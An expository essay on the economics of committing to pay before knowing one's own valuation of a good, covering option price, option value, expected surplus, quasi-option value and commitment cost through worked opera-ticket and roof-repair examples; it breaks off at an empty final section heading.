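# Committing to Pay Before You Know What a Good Is Worth to You

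## Setting a price before and after you know your own valuation

People often have to decide what they will pay for something before they know how much they will value it. Students enrol before they know whether the subject suits them, and towns approve money for dams before they know how dry the coming years will be. Economists study how to measure benefits and design contracts in such cases, while philosophers ask how preferences change and whether it is rational to keep a commitment.

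A buyer who has never been to an opera is considering a season ticket. They think there is a 0.4 probability that they will like opera, in which case the ticket is worth 100 to them, and a 0.6 probability that they won't, in which case it is worth 20 for an evening out and something to talk about. The ticket's expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. The buyer has to decide today. How much should they agree to pay?

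The figures 100 and 20 are valuations, meaning the most the buyer would pay for the ticket once they know how much they like opera. Willingness to pay is a broader term for the highest payment at which a person is no worse off with the good than without it, judged at a stated moment, and the choice of moment matters a good deal. In *Miswanting*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) describes willingness to pay as the free market's answer to what a thing is worth. He considers it a generally reasonable answer, partly because it does not force people to buy what they think is not worth the money. But in *Willingness To Pay*, Sunstein (2025) warns that it tracks a person's welfare less well for goods they have no experience of, as is the case with opera for this buyer.

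### Three moments

Ex ante means before the buyer learns their valuation. At that point, a risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average result, would pay up to 52. The buyer may already know something relevant. In a model that Courty and Li introduced in 2000, and that *Screening Frontiers* (2026) takes up, the buyer signs the contract knowing one thing about themselves that is correlated with the value they will later discover, such as a fondness for musicals if the good is opera. A prior, meaning the probabilities a person holds before learning their valuation (here 0.4 and 0.6), is based on evidence of this kind.

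At the interim stage, each person knows their own valuation but not other people's, while ex post everyone knows everything relevant. If a ticket's value doesn't depend on anyone else, the buyer would pay the same amount at both stages, either 100 or 20. The amounts can differ when other people matter. Suppose the buyer loved a trial evening and values the season at 100, but the company will put it on only if enough others subscribe, which has a one-half chance of happening. A nonrefundable ticket is then worth 50 to a risk-neutral buyer at the interim stage. Ex post, it is worth 100 if the season goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't.

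*Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism with Signaling* (2024) calls a buyer "ex-interim rational" if they buy whenever their expected valuation is at least the price, and "ex-post rational" if they decide after learning the quality of the item. Most economists would call the first buyer's position ex ante, since that buyer does not yet know their own valuation. At a price of 40, the ex-interim rational buyer would certainly take the season ticket, and the ex-post rational buyer would take it with probability 0.4.

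A price of 40 is a good deal before the buyer knows their valuation, with an average gain of 12. Once they know it, they are either 60 ahead or 20 behind, and the loss is more likely. A buyer who signs at 40 and later regrets it may have made no mistake at either point.

The same shift occurs when economists judge arrangements among many people. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and whether they account for people's incentives to misreport what they know. They also gave an example of a rule that is efficient given those incentives but that everyone in the economy might vote to reject. A claim that an arrangement is good for the people in it is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when their welfare is measured.

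### Expected utility and risk

Few people are neutral to risk when the sums are large. In the standard theory, each outcome has a number called its utility, and an option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. A person is risk averse if each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. For example, if someone's utility is the square root of the money they receive, a coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of half of 10, or 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so this person values the toss the same as a sure 25, even though it pays 50 on average.

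A buyer who pays 52 for the season ticket ends up 48 ahead or 32 behind. A risk-averse buyer who treats these results like cash winnings and losses will agree only to a price below 52. But the ticket provides opera rather than cash, and the buyer may have more use for money in one case than in the other. The largest sure payment they would commit to, which economists call the option price, can therefore be above or below the average.

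Risk also makes the ex ante valuation harder to establish than the ex post ones. The square-root person and a risk-neutral person rank all sure sums in the same order, but the first values the toss at 25 and the second at 50. Finding an ex post valuation requires knowing only which of two sure outcomes a person prefers. Finding the ex ante valuation also requires knowing how strongly they prefer it, as revealed by their choices among gambles. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, make this point about shoppers who do not yet know which products they will consider, and ask what transfer would compensate them for a change in prices. A transfer set in advance has to be the same whichever products the shopper goes on to consider, and it generally does not equal the average of the transfers that would be right afterwards. The paper bases its main results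 on the ex post measure because it needs no assumption about attitudes to gambles.

### What the buyer may not know

The buyer's ignorance can concern circumstances, tastes or values.

Circumstances are facts about the good or the buyer's situation, such as whether the lead soprano will fall ill or whether the buyer's job will move to another city. The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017) lists future income, the prices of other goods, and doubts about supply, such as whether bad weather or a chemical spill will spoil the fishing in a newly stocked lake. It counts tastes as a further source of uncertainty, but its example is a skier who cannot predict how well their knees will hold up. That is closer to a circumstance, because the skier may love skiing as much as ever and be unable to do it.

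The opera buyer is uncertain about their own taste. They could know the cast, the programme and their own diary and still not know whether they will enjoy it. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit. Tasting it for the first time teaches a person both what it is like and how they value it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a dispute over whether people can assign probabilities to tastes they have not yet discovered. Zimmerman and Ullman argue that people can choose sensibly among unfamiliar things by reasoning from familiar ones; someone who has eaten green and red grapes has a fair idea of what a yellow one tastes like. Moss raises a difficulty about relying on other people's reports. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those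 who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Similarly, if 40 percent of newcomers come to love opera, but only 10 percent of newcomers who dislike musicals do, then an opera buyer who dislikes musicals should expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 from the ticket, rather than the 52 calculated with a probability of 0.4. Better information about people like the buyer would reduce this practical difficulty.

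Better information does not help in the same way when values are in doubt. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person cares about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these personally transformative. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) states that they cause trouble for decision theory because they change the person's utility function, which the theory uses to rank the options.

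A season at the opera might transform a buyer who now lives for weekends in the mountains and finds opera-goers insufferable. Afterwards, they would gladly pay 100 for the next season and think the mountains a waste of time, but today they would pay 30 to avoid becoming that person. Even if they foresee all of this perfectly, they may not know whether to count the ticket as a gain of 100 or a loss of 30. A buyer who is unsure of their circumstances or tastes lacks information but has one standard throughout, whereas this buyer has two standards and no obvious reason to prefer either.

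Money is also a less reliable measure of value across such a change. A self who has stopped caring about possessions will part with 100 easily, so a high figure may reflect a low regard for money as much as a high regard for opera. Averaging it with a thriftier self's figure then combines amounts in different units. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The choice then resembles a group decision, which needs a rule for how much weight each self gets.

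### What makes a promise to pay a commitment

The buyer offers 52 on the assumption that they will pay regardless of what they learn. A buyer who can cancel for free will pay 40 if they like opera and nothing if they do not, so the box office will collect 16 on average.

Economists express the difference through participation constraints, which require that joining an arrangement makes nobody worse off, judged at a chosen moment. If the buyer commits ex ante, the only constraint is that the price must not exceed 52. If they can still leave after learning their valuation, there are two constraints, because the price must not exceed 100 or 20. The highest single price at which the buyer always stays is therefore 20. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) shows more generally that whoever organises a trade can collect larger participation charges from people who join before they learn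 their own valuations than from people who join afterwards. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the timing of commitment interacts with people's private information.

A contract, a deposit or the buyer's reputation can turn a promise into a commitment. With a contract, a court will make the disappointed buyer pay the 40. A deposit secures the whole price without a court if it is more than 20. Once the buyer has paid the deposit, they compare only the remainder with what the ticket is worth to them, so a buyer who values it at 20 will still pay any remainder below 20. Reputation can also secure payment if people who matter to the buyer would hear of the default. Paying leaves the disappointed buyer 20 worse off than cancelling, so they will keep the promise if they would lose more than 20 from the damage to their reputation.

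The last and less familiar way to commit is to have a disposition to pay that another person can predict. Suppose a friend offers to buy the ticket now and collect the 40 after the first few performances. There is no contract or deposit, and nobody else will hear of it. The friend knows the buyer well and makes the offer only because they expect the buyer to pay even if the opera turns out to be boring. If the friend expected the buyer to back out, there would be no offer, and the buyer would miss an average gain of 12. Unlike in the other three cases, when the bad news comes, the friend has already bought the ticket and nothing outside the buyer makes paying cheaper than refusing.

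### Flat and contingent bills

A flat bill stays the same whatever the buyer's valuation turns out to be, while a contingent bill varies with it. The most direct contingent bill for the season ticket would charge 100 to a buyer who likes opera and 20 to one who does not. But only the buyer knows whether they like opera, so any buyer would claim not to and pay 20. Workable contingent bills therefore depend on something other people can see, such as whether the buyer cancels or how often they attend.

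Suppose the company asks for a deposit of only 10, with 30 to follow. The disappointed buyer now cancels and loses the 10. The buyer would pay the same if the ticket were priced at 40 and could be returned for a refund of 30. Alaei and colleagues (2025) study refunds of this kind in *Deterministic Refund Mechanisms*, where the buyer tries the item, learns its value privately, and then keeps it or sends it back. The company could also charge 10 for membership and 6 for each performance. A buyer would then go ten times if they turned out to like opera and once if they didn't.

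| Bill | Pays if they like opera | Pays if they do not | Average payment | Gain if they like opera | Gain if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bill of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Deposit of 10, then 30 or cancel | 40 | 10 | 22 | 60 | −10 |
| Membership 10, plus 6 a performance | 70 | 16 | 37.6 | 30 | 4 |

The membership scheme brings in nearly as much as the flat bill, and the buyer never regrets joining, whatever the good turns out to be worth to them. A flat bill would have to be 20 or less to avoid regret at every valuation.

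The economist Daniel Graham (1984), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, defended contingent bills for public projects against the complaint that governments could not collect them. A national park such as Yellowstone can combine a fixed tax with a visitor charge, so that people pay more if they turn out to want the park. A dam can combine a fixed tax with a water charge, so that farmers pay more in dry years, when the dam is worth more to them. Graham added that a truly flat bill is harder to picture, since almost every real tax varies with income, property or spending. His reply answers the complaint about collection well, but use is only a rough sign of value. An opera lover who spends the winter ill in bed pays 10, while someone who attends every week to please a spouse pays 70.

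Often no such scheme is available and the buyer faces a flat price, which leaves three questions. How much should they agree to pay in advance, given that 52 is the right limit only for a risk-neutral buyer? How should they average over the versions of themselves that would exist under each outcome, especially if those versions would differ in what they care about as well as in what they enjoy? If they promised 40, then learn that the ticket is worth only 20 to them and that nothing will force them to pay, should they pay?

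## The most a person would pay for certain, compared with the average of later valuations

A risk-neutral buyer can agree to pay up to 52 for the season ticket. The limit is different for a risk-averse buyer, and economists describe it by comparing a sure payment, fixed in advance, with the average of what the ticket might later be worth to that buyer.

A state is one way the buyer's valuation could turn out. State i has probability pᵢ, and the buyer has wealth wᵢ in that state. Let uᵢ(w, with) be the buyer's utility in state i from having wealth w and the good, and uᵢ(w, without) the utility from having wealth w without it.

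- The surplus in state i, Sᵢ, is the buyer's willingness to pay once they know that state i is the actual one: uᵢ(wᵢ − Sᵢ, with) = uᵢ(wᵢ, without). The expected surplus is the average of these amounts, ES = Σ pᵢSᵢ.
- The option price, OP, is the largest payment the buyer would commit to ex ante, the same in every state: Σ pᵢuᵢ(wᵢ − OP, with) = Σ pᵢuᵢ(wᵢ, without).
- The option value is the difference between them, OV = OP − ES.

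"Option value" is an unfortunate name because it suggests something worth having, but the quantity can be negative. Option value also differs from the value of waiting for more information, which some economists call quasi-option value.

### A ticket and a repair

Suppose the buyer has wealth of 200 and logarithmic utility, so that wealth w has utility ln w. An extra unit of money then adds about 1/w, which means it matters half as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose also, for now, that the ticket is as good as money: owning it is like having 100 more if the buyer likes opera and 20 more if they do not. The option price solves

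0.4 ln(300 − OP) + 0.6 ln(220 − OP) = ln 200,

which gives about 48.4. The expected surplus is 52, so the option value is about −3.6. A buyer who agreed to pay 50 would be accepting a worse prospect than staying at home, even though 50 is less than the ticket is worth on average.

Now suppose the same person owns a house with a weak roof. With probability 0.4 the roof will fail this winter and cost them 120, leaving them with 80. A repair today would make good the loss. Its option price solves

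ln(200 − OP) = 0.4 ln 80 + 0.6 ln 200,

which gives about 61.4. Ex post, the repair is worth 120 if the roof would have failed and nothing if it would have held, or 48 on average. The option value is about +13.4.

The signs differ because the ticket adds to the spread of outcomes and the repair removes it. Larson and McConnell (1988) show in *Toward a New Option Value* that option value equals the risk premium before a change minus the risk premium after it. The risk premium is the gap between a person's average wealth and the sure sum they would consider just as good. Without the repair, the owner's wealth averages 152 but is only as good as a sure 138.6, so the premium is 13.4, and the repair reduces it to zero. The opera buyer starts with a sure 200 and therefore no premium. After paying 48.4 for the ticket, they have the equivalent of 251.6 or 171.6, which averages 203.6 but is only as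 good as the original 200, so the premium rises to 3.6.

### The quarrel over the sign

Economists began with the example of a park, and for about fifteen years they disagreed over whether option value could be negative.

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that a good people consume individually can also benefit people who are not buying it. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell Weisbrod's example of a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner can charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue still does not cover the costs, an economist would ordinarily recommend closing the park. Weisbrod objected that other people would pay something to keep the chance of visiting, including some who will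 never come. The owner cannot charge them at the gate, so the park may close even though it is worth more than it costs. Weisbrod expected this to matter most for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very costly to bring back once production stops. The other examples were hospitals and urban transit.

If such payments come on top of expected surplus, the usual way of counting benefits omits them. Millard Long thought they were not additional, and in 1967 called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay replied that the would-be visitor is buying relief from uncertainty, much as one buys insurance. Byerlee (1971) then pointed out that risk aversion can also lower the payment, because a cautious person pays less for an uncertain gain than its average value.

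Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, answered that Byerlee had counted only one of two possible losses. A person may pay for access and never use it, or may decline to pay and later want the good but be unable to get it. With both losses in the model, Cicchetti and Freeman found that a risk-averse person's option value is never negative. They concluded that a planner who counted only the surplus of the expected number of visitors would badly undervalue a park with many potential visitors who are each unlikely to come.

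A year later Richard Schmalensee, using the same definitions, found that option value could be positive or negative, depending on a person's preferences and circumstances. Cicchetti and Freeman's result would mean that every study using expected surplus had undervalued conservation, and that some dams that had narrowly passed a cost-benefit test should have failed it. Under Schmalensee's result, there was no general correction to make, and he recommended expected surplus as the best available approximation. Peter Bohm agreed in 1975 that option value could take either sign, but he preferred the option price because nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate each person's expected surplus, while researchers can at least ask people what they would pay now.

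### Why the two proofs disagreed

In *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, Anderson (1980), who is not Reiling's co-author, traced the conflict to two assumptions that Cicchetti and Freeman had made and Schmalensee had not.

The argument begins from common ground. Paying the option price in every state leaves the buyer with the same expected utility as going without the good, and so does paying the exact surplus in each state. Since each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, comparing the two sets of payments yields

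Σ pᵢmᵢ(OP − Sᵢ) ≥ 0,

where mᵢ is the utility of one more unit of money in state i, after the buyer has paid the option price. In other words, the option price is at least a weighted average of the surpluses, but the weights are pᵢmᵢ rather than the bare probabilities. If money matters equally in every state, the weights reduce to the probabilities and option value cannot be negative. If money matters more in the states where the good is worth less, the weighted average falls below the expected surplus, and the option price may fall below it too.

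With the ticket, the disappointed buyer is poorer, so money matters more to them, and the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The inequality then implies only that the option price is at least 45.

Cicchetti and Freeman had ruled such cases out. They assumed that a person with a given income is equally well off whether or not they turn out to want the good, so long as it is available. They also assumed, without stating it, that the person's income is the same in every state. Together these assumptions mean that whoever buys the option has the same utility in every state, as the owner of the repaired roof does. Anderson accepted that the proof was correct under these assumptions but thought that very few practical investments met them. Reiling and Anderson said the equal-utility assumption required "a giant leap of faith".

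The assumption does describe a recognisable kind of person, however. For the buyer in the worked example, a taste for opera is a windfall. With a ticket it leaves them the equivalent of 100 richer, and without one they are no worse off than if they had never had the taste. Imagine a second buyer for whom the taste is more like a craving. If they can go to the opera, they are as well off as they would have been without the craving, and if they can't, they are the equivalent of 100 worse off. Let a milder craving cost them 20 in the other state. Without the ticket, this buyer faces the equivalent of 100 with probability 0.4 or 180 with probability 0.6, and their option price solves

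ln(200 − OP) = 0.4 ln 100 + 0.6 ln 180,

which gives about 57.7. Their option value is about +5.7.

Once they know their tastes, the two buyers behave identically. Each will pay at most 100 or 20 for the ticket, depending on their tastes, and these amounts would be the same if they were richer. So even from a complete record of ticket sales, you couldn't tell which of them would have paid 48.4 in advance and which 57.7.

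Bhattacharya and Martin's result for shoppers also holds here. The ex ante amount generally differs from the average ex post amount, and only the ex ante amount requires a cardinal measure of utility, one that captures how large the differences between outcomes are as well as their order. Replacing ln w with the square root of w in the worked cases leaves every ranking of sure outcomes unchanged, and the surpluses stay at 100 and 20 for the ticket and at 120 and 0 for the repair. But the option price rises from 48.4 to 50.2 for the ticket and falls from 61.4 to 54.5 for the repair.

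Choices among gambles would supply the missing information, but Larson and McConnell doubt that there are many to observe when people are uncertain about their own future tastes. Anglers who do not know what they will catch, by contrast, reveal something about their attitude to risk every time they choose where to fish.

By 1984 Freeman, co-author of the 1971 proof, was describing option value simply as the difference between an ex ante measure and an ex post one, in a paper that appears in Smith, Desvousges and Freeman (1985), *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks*. On that description, it is a mistake to treat option value as a further benefit to visitors, and an analyst who already has the option price doesn't need to add anything to it.

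### Every bill the buyer would just accept

A flat 48.4 and a contingent bill of 100 or 20 are two ways of charging for the ticket that leave the buyer exactly as well off as if they had never heard of it. There are many others. In 1981 Graham put them all on one curve, the willingness-to-pay locus. If the bill is a when the buyer likes opera and b when they do not, the locus for the ticket is every pair that satisfies

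0.4 ln(300 − a) + 0.6 ln(220 − b) = ln 200.

For the repair, let a be the bill if the roof would have failed and b the bill if it would have held:

0.4 ln(200 − a) + 0.6 ln(200 − b) = 0.4 ln 80 + 0.6 ln 200.

| Good and bill | Payment in the state with probability 0.4 | Payment in the state with probability 0.6 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, flat | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Ticket, equal to the valuation | 100 | 20 | 52.0 |
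| Ticket, steeper still | 120 | 5.4 | 51.3 |
| Repair, flat | 61.4 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Repair, partly contingent | 100 | 27.6 | 56.6 |
| Repair, equal to the valuation | 120 | 0 | 48.0 |

The buyer is indifferent among the three ticket bills, and the owner among the three repair bills, but the bills bring in different average amounts for whoever collects the money. On average, the contingent ticket bill of 100 or 20 brings in 3.6 more than the flat one, and the flat repair bill brings in 13.4 more than a bill equal to the valuation.

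Average receipts are highest where one more unit of money would matter equally to the payer in every state. *On Supply Side Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi and Myers, 1989), which sets out the locus formally, follows Graham in calling this the fair bet point. A ticket buyer who pays 100 if they like opera and 20 if they don't has the equivalent of 200 either way, so the bill insures them against disliking opera, and they pay for that insurance. The repair already insures the homeowner, and a flat bill keeps them insured, with 138.6 whatever the winter brings. A bill of 120 or nothing, depending on the winter, would put them back at 80 or 200, the gamble they wanted to escape, so they will pay no premium for it.

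*Welfare effects of changes in environmental quality under individual uncertainty about use* estimates such curves for real people who might or might not go trout fishing, using their yes-or-no answers to a survey about protecting lakes in the northeastern United States from acid rain.

The fair bet point usually differs from the other bills, although it coincides with one of them in each of the two worked cases. Suppose a cheaper patch would offset only 60 of the 120 that a failed roof costs. The expected surplus is 24 and the option price is about 34.1. The fair bet point is a bill of about 1.4 if the roof fails and 61.4 if it holds, which averages 37.4. Is the patch worth having if it costs 36?

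### Which payment measures the benefit

Graham's answer depends on whether people face the risk together or separately. The test is whether a project, judged before anyone knows which state will occur, could make some people better off and nobody worse off, with suitable payments between them. That requires a set of bills that everyone would accept and that together cover the cost in every state.

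Suppose 10,000 identical households could each have their roof patched for 36. If a single storm decides whether all the roofs fail, every household is in the same state, and each must contribute 36 whichever state that is. They will not agree, because the most each would pay in both states is 34.1. If the roofs instead fail independently, about 4,000 will fail. An organiser who charges those households 1.4 and the rest 61.4 will collect close to 37.4 per household, which covers the cost. Graham therefore measures benefit by the option price when similar people face a collective risk and the cost is certain, and by the average payment at the fair bet point when the risks are individual. Graham (1992), in *Public Expenditure under Uncertainty*, later gave general criteria for whether public spending can make everyone better off.

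Robert Mendelsohn and William Strang objected that a government which collects more than the expected surplus must also be providing insurance. They asked why it does not then offer that insurance without the project. Graham replied by asking what the insurance would be against. A national park creates the uncertainty about whether a person will want to visit it, so without the park there is nothing to insure.

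The reply works for the opera ticket but not for the roofs, where the risk existed before anyone proposed a patch. A fund that pooled the losses without patching would leave every household with 152, and each would give up to 13.4 to join. Adding the patch prevents average damage of 24 but costs 36, so patching and pooling together leave a household 1.4 better off, compared with 13.4 for pooling alone. The patch passes Graham's test only because it is combined with insurance that the households could have had more cheaply by itself.

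Graham had a better answer to those who would fall back on expected surplus because contingent bills are hard to collect. He pointed out that expected surplus is itself the average of a contingent bill. If the opera company cannot find out who likes opera, it cannot collect 100 from some buyers and 20 from others, and no one will ever pay it the average of 52.

This is the main reason many economists have settled on the option price. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, argues that expected surplus would be an appropriate measure of welfare if governments could settle compensation after the uncertainty was resolved, or if people could trade claims that pay out in one state and not another. Neither is generally possible, so Graham-Tomasi considers expected surplus irrelevant under present institutions. The opera buyer faces a flat price, and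 the option price is by definition the most they can pay without expecting to be worse off.

Expected surplus can also rank options in the wrong order. Larson and McConnell cite Jay Helms's demonstration that it is not always a valid guide to welfare, and they say the same of the fair bet point. If the buyer in the first worked case could have either the ticket or 50 in cash for free, they would take the cash, because the ticket is as good to them as a sure gain of 49.1. Expected surplus and the fair bet point both value the ticket at 52 and so rank it above the cash.

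The option price has a milder version of the same fault. Graham-Tomasi and Myers show that it can misrank projects when there are several to choose from. If the cash were 48.7, the buyer would choose the ticket, yet they would pay up to 48.7 for the cash and only 48.4 for the ticket. Paying first makes them poorer, and the same risk matters more to a poorer person. For choices among several projects, Graham-Tomasi and Myers therefore prefer to use the sure sum a person would accept in place of each one, which is 49.1 for the ticket.

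Another criticism, if correct, would make the distinction unimportant for public projects. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk almost vanishes when enough people share it. If 100 people, each with wealth of 200, equally divided a cash prize of either 100 or 20, their combined risk premium would be about 0.04, compared with about 2.9 if one of them received the whole prize. Reiling and Anderson concluded from this argument that adjusting public accounts for option value was either impossible or unwarranted, though they still thought the option price was the best measure for an individual. Schmalensee responded that the benefits of public investment usually go mainly to a fraction of society. The argument is weaker still when tastes are uncertain, because people can share a financial risk but can't share one person's risk of being disappointed by opera.

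All of these measures assume that people maximise expected utility. Cory, Colby and Carpenter argue in *Uncertain Recreation Quality and Wildlife Valuation* that the right measure depends on whether people do so, and on their attitudes to risk and to uncertain quality. They also argue that for some groups of wildlife users, none of the conventional measures applies.

*Option Price and Option Value*, a textbook chapter, reports that economists now generally regard the option price as the correct measure under uncertainty, but that analysts dealing with significant risks almost always calculate expected surplus instead. They have a practical reason, since they can often estimate surplus from what people buy, whereas finding an option price usually takes an expensive survey. Graham-Tomasi points out that knowing the sign of option value can sometimes save that expense. If an analyst knows that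 option value is positive, any project that passes on expected surplus would also pass on the option price. The roof repair has an expected surplus of 48, so it is worth buying at 45. At a price of 55, the owner would still gain, but the analyst couldn't tell this from the expected surplus and the sign of option value alone.

The sign of the difference between option price and expected surplus is easiest to establish when people know their tastes and incomes and are unsure only about supply. Graham-Tomasi and Myers prove that if a project then replaces a risky supply with a certain one, its option price is at least the expected surplus. They also reproduce Feenberg and Mills's bound on the size of the gap, which analysts can use if they know how much the value of an extra unit of money can vary between states. The opera company can't use either result as a shortcut, because its customers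 are unsure of their tastes, and whether they would pay 48.4 or 57.7 depends on whether a love of opera would be a windfall to them or a craving.

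## Committing now or waiting to find out

The limits of 52 for a risk-neutral buyer and 48.4 for a cautious one both assume that the buyer must buy the season ticket today or go without it. Often the buyer could also wait. Suppose the opera company is holding a free open rehearsal next month, after which the buyer will know whether they like opera, and will still be selling season tickets then at a price s between 20 and 100.

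A risk-neutral buyer who commits today at price p gains 52 − p on average. If they wait, they will buy only if they turn out to like opera, so their average gain is 0.4(100 − s). Committing today is worth it only if

52 − p ≥ 0.4(100 − s), which means p ≤ 12 + 0.4s.

If the later ticket costs 100, waiting gains the buyer nothing and the limit is still 52. If it costs 60, waiting is worth 16 and the limit drops to 36. A buyer who turns out to like opera will end up with a ticket either way, so buying early saves them only the later price of 60. A buyer who doesn't like opera gets 20 from the early ticket. The limit is the weighted average of these amounts, 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36. At a price of 45, the buyer should therefore turn down the early ticket, even though it is worth 52 to them on average.

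Waiting is worth less if the tickets might sell out. If the probability of a sell-out is q, the most the buyer should pay today is 52 − 0.4(1 − q)(100 − s), which is 44 when the later price s is 60 and q is 0.5. A refund also makes it safer to commit. If the buyer can return today's ticket after the rehearsal for an amount r, between 20 and the later price, they can pay up to 0.4s + 0.6r today.

| What the buyer could do after the rehearsal | Most they should pay today |
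|---|---|
| Nothing, because today is the only chance | 52 |
| Buy at 100 | 52 |
| Buy at 60 | 36 |
| Buy at 60, with an even chance of a sell-out | 44 |
| Buy at 60, or return today's ticket for 30 | 42 |
| Buy at 20 | 20 |

If the company refunds the full price, the buyer can pay up to 60 today, because buying early is then no different from buying later. For a nonrefundable ticket, they could pay only up to 52.

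The chance to wait can lower the buyer's limit much more than caution does. Caution alone lowered it by only 3.6, while the chance to buy later at 60 lowers the cautious buyer's limit by about another 15, to 33.5.

All of this depends on the rehearsal being informative. If the buyer can find out whether they like opera only by attending a full season, they will know no more next month than they do now. In that case they should pay up to 52 today, or up to the later price if that is lower.

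### Quasi-option value

Economists first studied the gain from waiting in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered irreversible development. Suppose a quarry in a valley would earn a council 60, whether it opened this year or next. Leaving the valley alone is worth 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, and a wildlife study will show which by next year. If the council ignores the study, it will compare 60 with the valley's average value of 52 and start digging now. If it waits, it can keep the valley when that is worth 100 and dig when it is worth 20, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76.

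The difference of 16 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The council should pay up to 16 to keep the decision open for a year. If the council had forgotten about the study, a tax of 16 on digging this year would lead it to make the right choice.

The council in this example is risk neutral, so its option value is zero. Quasi-option value can arise without risk aversion, but only if there is something to learn and the choice is hard to reverse. If the council preserves the valley now, it can still dig next year, but it can't undo the digging.

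The case for waiting also depends on information arriving with time, whether or not the land is developed. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed this. A council that could learn the valley's value only by digging up part of it would have less reason to hold back. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, and can't exceed it. Some of these conclusions need modifying when the council can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none.

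### The cost of commitment

*Willingness-to-Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment* (Zhao and Kling, 2000) applies the same reasoning to an ordinary purchase. In its example, an art lover can make an offer for a painting today or wait two weeks for an art dealer friend to inspect it. The buyer is risk neutral, the friend's opinion is free, and the painting will cost the same in two weeks. The only drawback to waiting is impatience, which the model represents by multiplying any later gain by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

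At each possible price p, the model compares the expected gain from buying now, u₁(p), with the expected gain from waiting, u₂(p). The gain from buying now allows for returning the painting at a cost if it disappoints. The gain from waiting counts only the cases where the friend's opinion makes the purchase look worthwhile. The buyer's willingness to pay today is the price at which u₁(p) = δu₂(p). Without the friend, the buyer would pay up to the price at which u₁(p) = 0. Zhao and Kling call the difference between these two prices the commitment cost.

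For the opera buyer, suppose that the ticket is nonrefundable, that it costs the same before and after the rehearsal, and that δ is 0.9. Then willingness to pay solves

52 − p = 0.9 × 0.4(100 − p),

which gives 25, so the commitment cost is 27. A less patient buyer with a δ of 0.5 would pay 40. A perfectly patient one would pay only 20, the least the ticket could be worth to them, because waiting costs them nothing and protects them from every bad purchase.

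Commitment cost is close to quasi-option value, but the units differ. At a price of 52 the quasi-option value is about 17.3, so a one-day discount of that size would persuade the buyer to commit. A permanent price cut would have to be the full 27, because a lower price next month also makes waiting more attractive.

Now suppose that the same person already owns the ticket and someone offers to buy it. If they sell today and then find that they love opera, they will have parted with something worth 100 to them. If they wait, they can sell only if the rehearsal bores them. The lowest price q that they will accept today solves

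q − 52 = 0.9 × 0.6(q − 20),

which gives about 89.6. So a person who values the ticket at 52 on average would pay at most 25 for it and demand almost 90 to give it up.

This bears on why people in experiments and surveys commonly ask far more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it. Zhao and Kling cite a review of more than 200 such observations from 45 studies, which found no standard preferences that could account for the gap. A popular explanation is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. In Zhao and Kling's account, owning the ticket doesn't change how much a person values it. They attribute the gap to experimenters asking for an answer on the spot, which leads buyers to offer less and sellers to ask more as compensation for giving up the chance to learn more. The gap should be smaller in shops, because customers can look around until further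 waiting isn't worth the trouble, and money-back guarantees and trial periods make a purchase easier to undo.

The size of the gap in the ticket example depends on the assumption that the buyer cannot resell the ticket and the seller cannot buy another. *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Kling, List and Zhao, 2010) drops this assumption by adding an outside market. The most a person will pay and the least an owner will accept then both equal the expected value of the good, minus the value of being able to buy later, plus the value of being able to sell later. If anyone can buy a ticket after the rehearsal for 60 or sell one for 30, both prices are 52 − 16 + 6 = 42.

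A gap now opens only if buyers and sellers disagree about the outside market. A prospective buyer who doubts that they could resell the ticket will pay only 36, while an owner who expects to get 30 for it will still ask 42. Kling and colleagues suggest that people may come to believe whatever suits their position, or that selling comes to mind more easily for owners. So once the theory allows for a market, it can explain the puzzle only with some added psychology.

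### Evidence from a lake, a card show and a supermarket

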